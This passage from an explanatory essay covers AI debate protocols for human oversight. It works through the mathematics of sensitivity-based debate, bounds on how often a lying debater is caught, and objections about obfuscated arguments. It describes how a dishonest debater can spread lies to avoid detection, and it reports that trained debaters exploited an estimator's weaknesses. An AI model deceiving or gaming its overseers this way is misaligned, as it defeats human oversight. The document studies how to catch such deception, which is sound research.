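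*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that training will find the best strategies, which are what the theorems describe. Guan and Hou trained a prover and an estimator on multiple-choice questions about long passages, with larger models standing in for the human judge. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives and the training method, not just the size of the models. That is hard to establish with a one-billion-parameter model, and they trained the estimator to be well calibrated instead of using the protocol's own reward. Still, training did not find the best strategies in this case.

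### Choosing where to look without knowing where the lie is

Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen present a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a limit $\rho$ and an aggregation rule that turns the truth values of the sub-claims into a verdict on the claim.

1. Alice says whether the claim is true.
2. She splits it into $q$ sub-claims and gives an alleged truth value for each. Under the rule, these values must produce her answer, or she loses.
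3. Bob computes how sensitive the verdict is to errors in her values. If the sensitivity exceeds $\rho$, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same computation. That sub-claim and Alice's value for it become the new claim and answer, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. After $d$ levels, a human judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her value for it is right.

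Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he never has to know which sub-claim is false.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the study of how many inputs a program must read to compute a function. Let $f$ be the aggregation rule and $z$ the list of Alice's alleged values. A set $B$ of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing all the values in $B$ changes the verdict. The fractional block sensitivity of $f$ at $z$ is the solution of a linear program, a problem of maximizing or minimizing a sum under linear constraints:

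$$\mathrm{fbs}_z(f) = \max \sum_{B} w_B \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_B \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ \sum_{B \ni i} w_B \le 1 \ \text{ for every sub-claim } i$$

The sums run over the sensitive blocks. Alice can best spread her lies by choosing a block $B$ at random with probability proportional to $w_B$ and lying about every sub-claim in it. She then always changes the verdict, but lies about any one sub-claim with probability at most $1/\mathrm{fbs}_z(f)$.

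Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each sub-claim a weight $t_i$:

$$\mathrm{fbs}_z(f) = \min \sum_{i} t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad t_i \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B$$

Bob picks sub-claim $i$, which has weight $t_i$, with probability $p_i = t_i / \sum_j t_j$. If Alice's answer is wrong, the sub-claims she lied about form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the verdict. The block's weight is at least 1 and the total weight is at most $\rho$, so Bob picks one of these sub-claims with probability at least $1/\rho$. The condition $\mathrm{fbs}_z(f) \le \rho$ is equivalent to $\rho$-stability.

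### Two thirds of the papers, or fifty of ninety-nine

The example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* is a claim that counts as true if a majority of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones she has lied about, since otherwise a majority would remain. Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds and finds a lie with probability

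$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The sensitivity is therefore 4. Suppose instead that Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. One lie is then enough to create a false majority, and Bob has to check all 50 papers to rule it out. The same reasoning gives the values in between, for 99 papers:

| Papers Alice counts as support | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Sensitivity | Chance that one pick finds a lie |
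|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

The protocol tests Alice's values under the aggregation rule but does not test the rule, so it helps only if the rule is right. If all the papers in a literature share a faulty method and nobody counts that as an error, every paper may pass the check and the claim may still be false.

### What the protocol guarantees

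Alice wins every debate by being honest, whatever Bob does, if her answer is right, she can solve the sub-claims, and she has splits with sensitivity at most $\rho$. If her answer is wrong, she loses each debate with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, whatever she does. Both guarantees hold for each individual question, and neither side's best strategy depends on the other's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than in a Stackelberg game, though the paper contains no training experiments.

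With sensitivity 4, width 99 and depth 3, a false answer loses at least one debate in $4^3 = 64$ on average. Each debate takes one human judgement, so catching a false answer with 99 per cent probability takes 293 judgements, whereas checking the whole tree would take 970,299.

These figures assume that the judge is never wrong about a sub-claim at the bottom. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects one true sub-claim in a hundred, independently in each debate. Over 293 debates, an honest Alice would then have about a 95 per cent chance of losing at least once, so a single loss would no longer prove that she had lied. A liar would lose at least about 2.5 per cent of debates, because the judge would also wrongly reject some of the true sub-claims in a false argument. Distinguishing that rate from an honest Alice's 1 per cent would take many more debates. The protocol limits the effect of Alice's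 errors much better than the effect of the judge's.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Take a tree in which every split has sensitivity at least $\rho$ and no two sub-claims at the bottom ask the same question. Treat an honest Bob and the judge as one checker who sees the whole tree and may ask for $m$ human judgements. For any such checker, there is another possible set of human judgements that reverses the right answer, but that changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most $m\rho^{-d}$. A checker who is right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in both cases therefore needs

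$$m \ge (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

With sensitivity 4, depth 3 and 90 per cent reliability, the lower bound is 52 judgements. Li and colleagues call the protocol instance-optimal because the bound applies to each particular tree, not only to the worst one. In doubly-efficient debate the judge may check only one step, but this doesn't contradict the bound, which also counts Bob's consultations. Bob has to predict human judgement at every step he redoes.

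The proof depends on treating human judgement as a black box. If the debaters knew something about how people reach judgements, a few answers might determine many others. Interactive proofs benefit greatly when the checker can use the computation's code, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with a human mind. They leave open whether some weaker assumption would help.

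### The sensitivity of accepted and rejected arguments

The measure also applies to attack graphs if we treat an argument's attackers as its sub-claims and the labelling rule as the aggregation rule, so that an argument is "in" exactly when all its attackers are "out". The calculation below follows from the definitions and is not from the papers above.

If Alice says an argument with $q$ attackers is in, she must say that all $q$ are out. A lie about any one of them would make her verdict false, so each attacker is a sensitive block by itself, every $t_i$ must be 1, and the sensitivity is $q$. If she says the argument is out, she must name at least one attacker that is in. If that verdict is false, every attacker she named is really out, so Bob will find a lie whichever one he picks, and the sensitivity is 1.

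In the original bridge dispute, the claim $c$ is in because both objections fail, and the sensitivity of $c$ is 2. After the opponents add the complaint about the inspector, $c$ is out because the corrosion objection succeeds, and the sensitivity of $c$ is 1.

In a tree where every argument has $q$ attackers, the levels alternate between the two cases. The published theorem uses the same $\rho$ for every level, which would give only a $q^{-d}$ chance of catching a lie. But its proof treats each level separately, so the sensitivities multiply, and when the number of levels $d$ is even, the chance is at least $q^{-d/2}$. For the 20-level tree with two attackers per argument, this bound is 1 in 1,024. A certificate gives the same square-root improvement for the same reason, since Bob is in effect picking a random line from the certificate that Alice would have to produce.

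On a tree of attacks, this protocol saves Alice from writing out the certificate, but it doesn't reduce how much the judge has to read. The judge needs about 4,700 debates to catch a lie with 99 per cent probability, but could determine whether Alice is lying by reading the certificate's 1,024 leaves.

Low sensitivity is also not the same as being hard to overturn. The section on enforcement compared two 20-level trees that both have a sensitivity of 1,024. Refuting a single leaf reverses the root in one, while the other takes 1,024 refutations. To support a false verdict in the second tree, Alice must lie about more leaves, but she also vouches for more leaves in total, so checking one of them at random is no more likely to find a lie.

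The sensitivity would be lower if a claim fell only when at least three of ten objections succeeded. A claim with no successful objections would then have a sensitivity of $10/3$ instead of 10. This rule may suit ten reviewers who each have a vague doubt, but it doesn't suit the bridge, where corroded steel is enough reason not to repair it even if every other objection fails.

### Sound arguments that one error would defeat

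Like the claim about the bridge, a proof is worthless if even one step is false. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes objected that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct. She praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

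Her comment concerned the original definition, which forbids sensitive arguments. The revised definition allows them, but they take more debates to check. Suppose a proof of 1,024 steps is split in half ten times, down to single steps. Each split has sensitivity 2, so a limit of $\rho = 2$ allows the proof, but catching one false step then takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ debates on average, and the judge could just as easily read the whole proof.

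Barnes would prefer a protocol that tests whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians can often tell quickly which lemma in a proof is doubtful, whereas nobody can tell which range contains the factor of a large number. Sensitivity is the same in both cases, so a protocol based on it penalizes the good proof as much as the deceptive argument about factors. Irving agreed with her general assessment, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their protocol may fail on questions that both debaters can answer.

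They give two replies. The first is that people should distrust a long chain of imprecise judgements that must all be correct. This is persuasive for legal or scientific evidence, but not for mathematics, where each step can be exact. The second is that debaters could write mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. Li and colleagues' protocol could presumably replace prover-estimator debate there.

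How much falls under "the rest" depends on how often debaters can find independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof, for the original definition, that a stable version of an argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports each of its basic claims. The proof uses majority votes, as von Neumann did to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. If three independent inspections of the bridge are each right 90 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. That falls to 90 per cent if all three copied their figures from one engineer's survey, and the judge may not be able to tell whether they did. Brown-Cohen and Irving list this as an open empirical problem.

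Many practical questions also combine both kinds of claim. A decision to repair the bridge might need a calculation of the load it can carry and evidence that the girders match the drawings. Lean can check the calculation, and several inspections can support the claim about the girders, but the decision needs both to be right, so the first split still has a sensitivity of 2.
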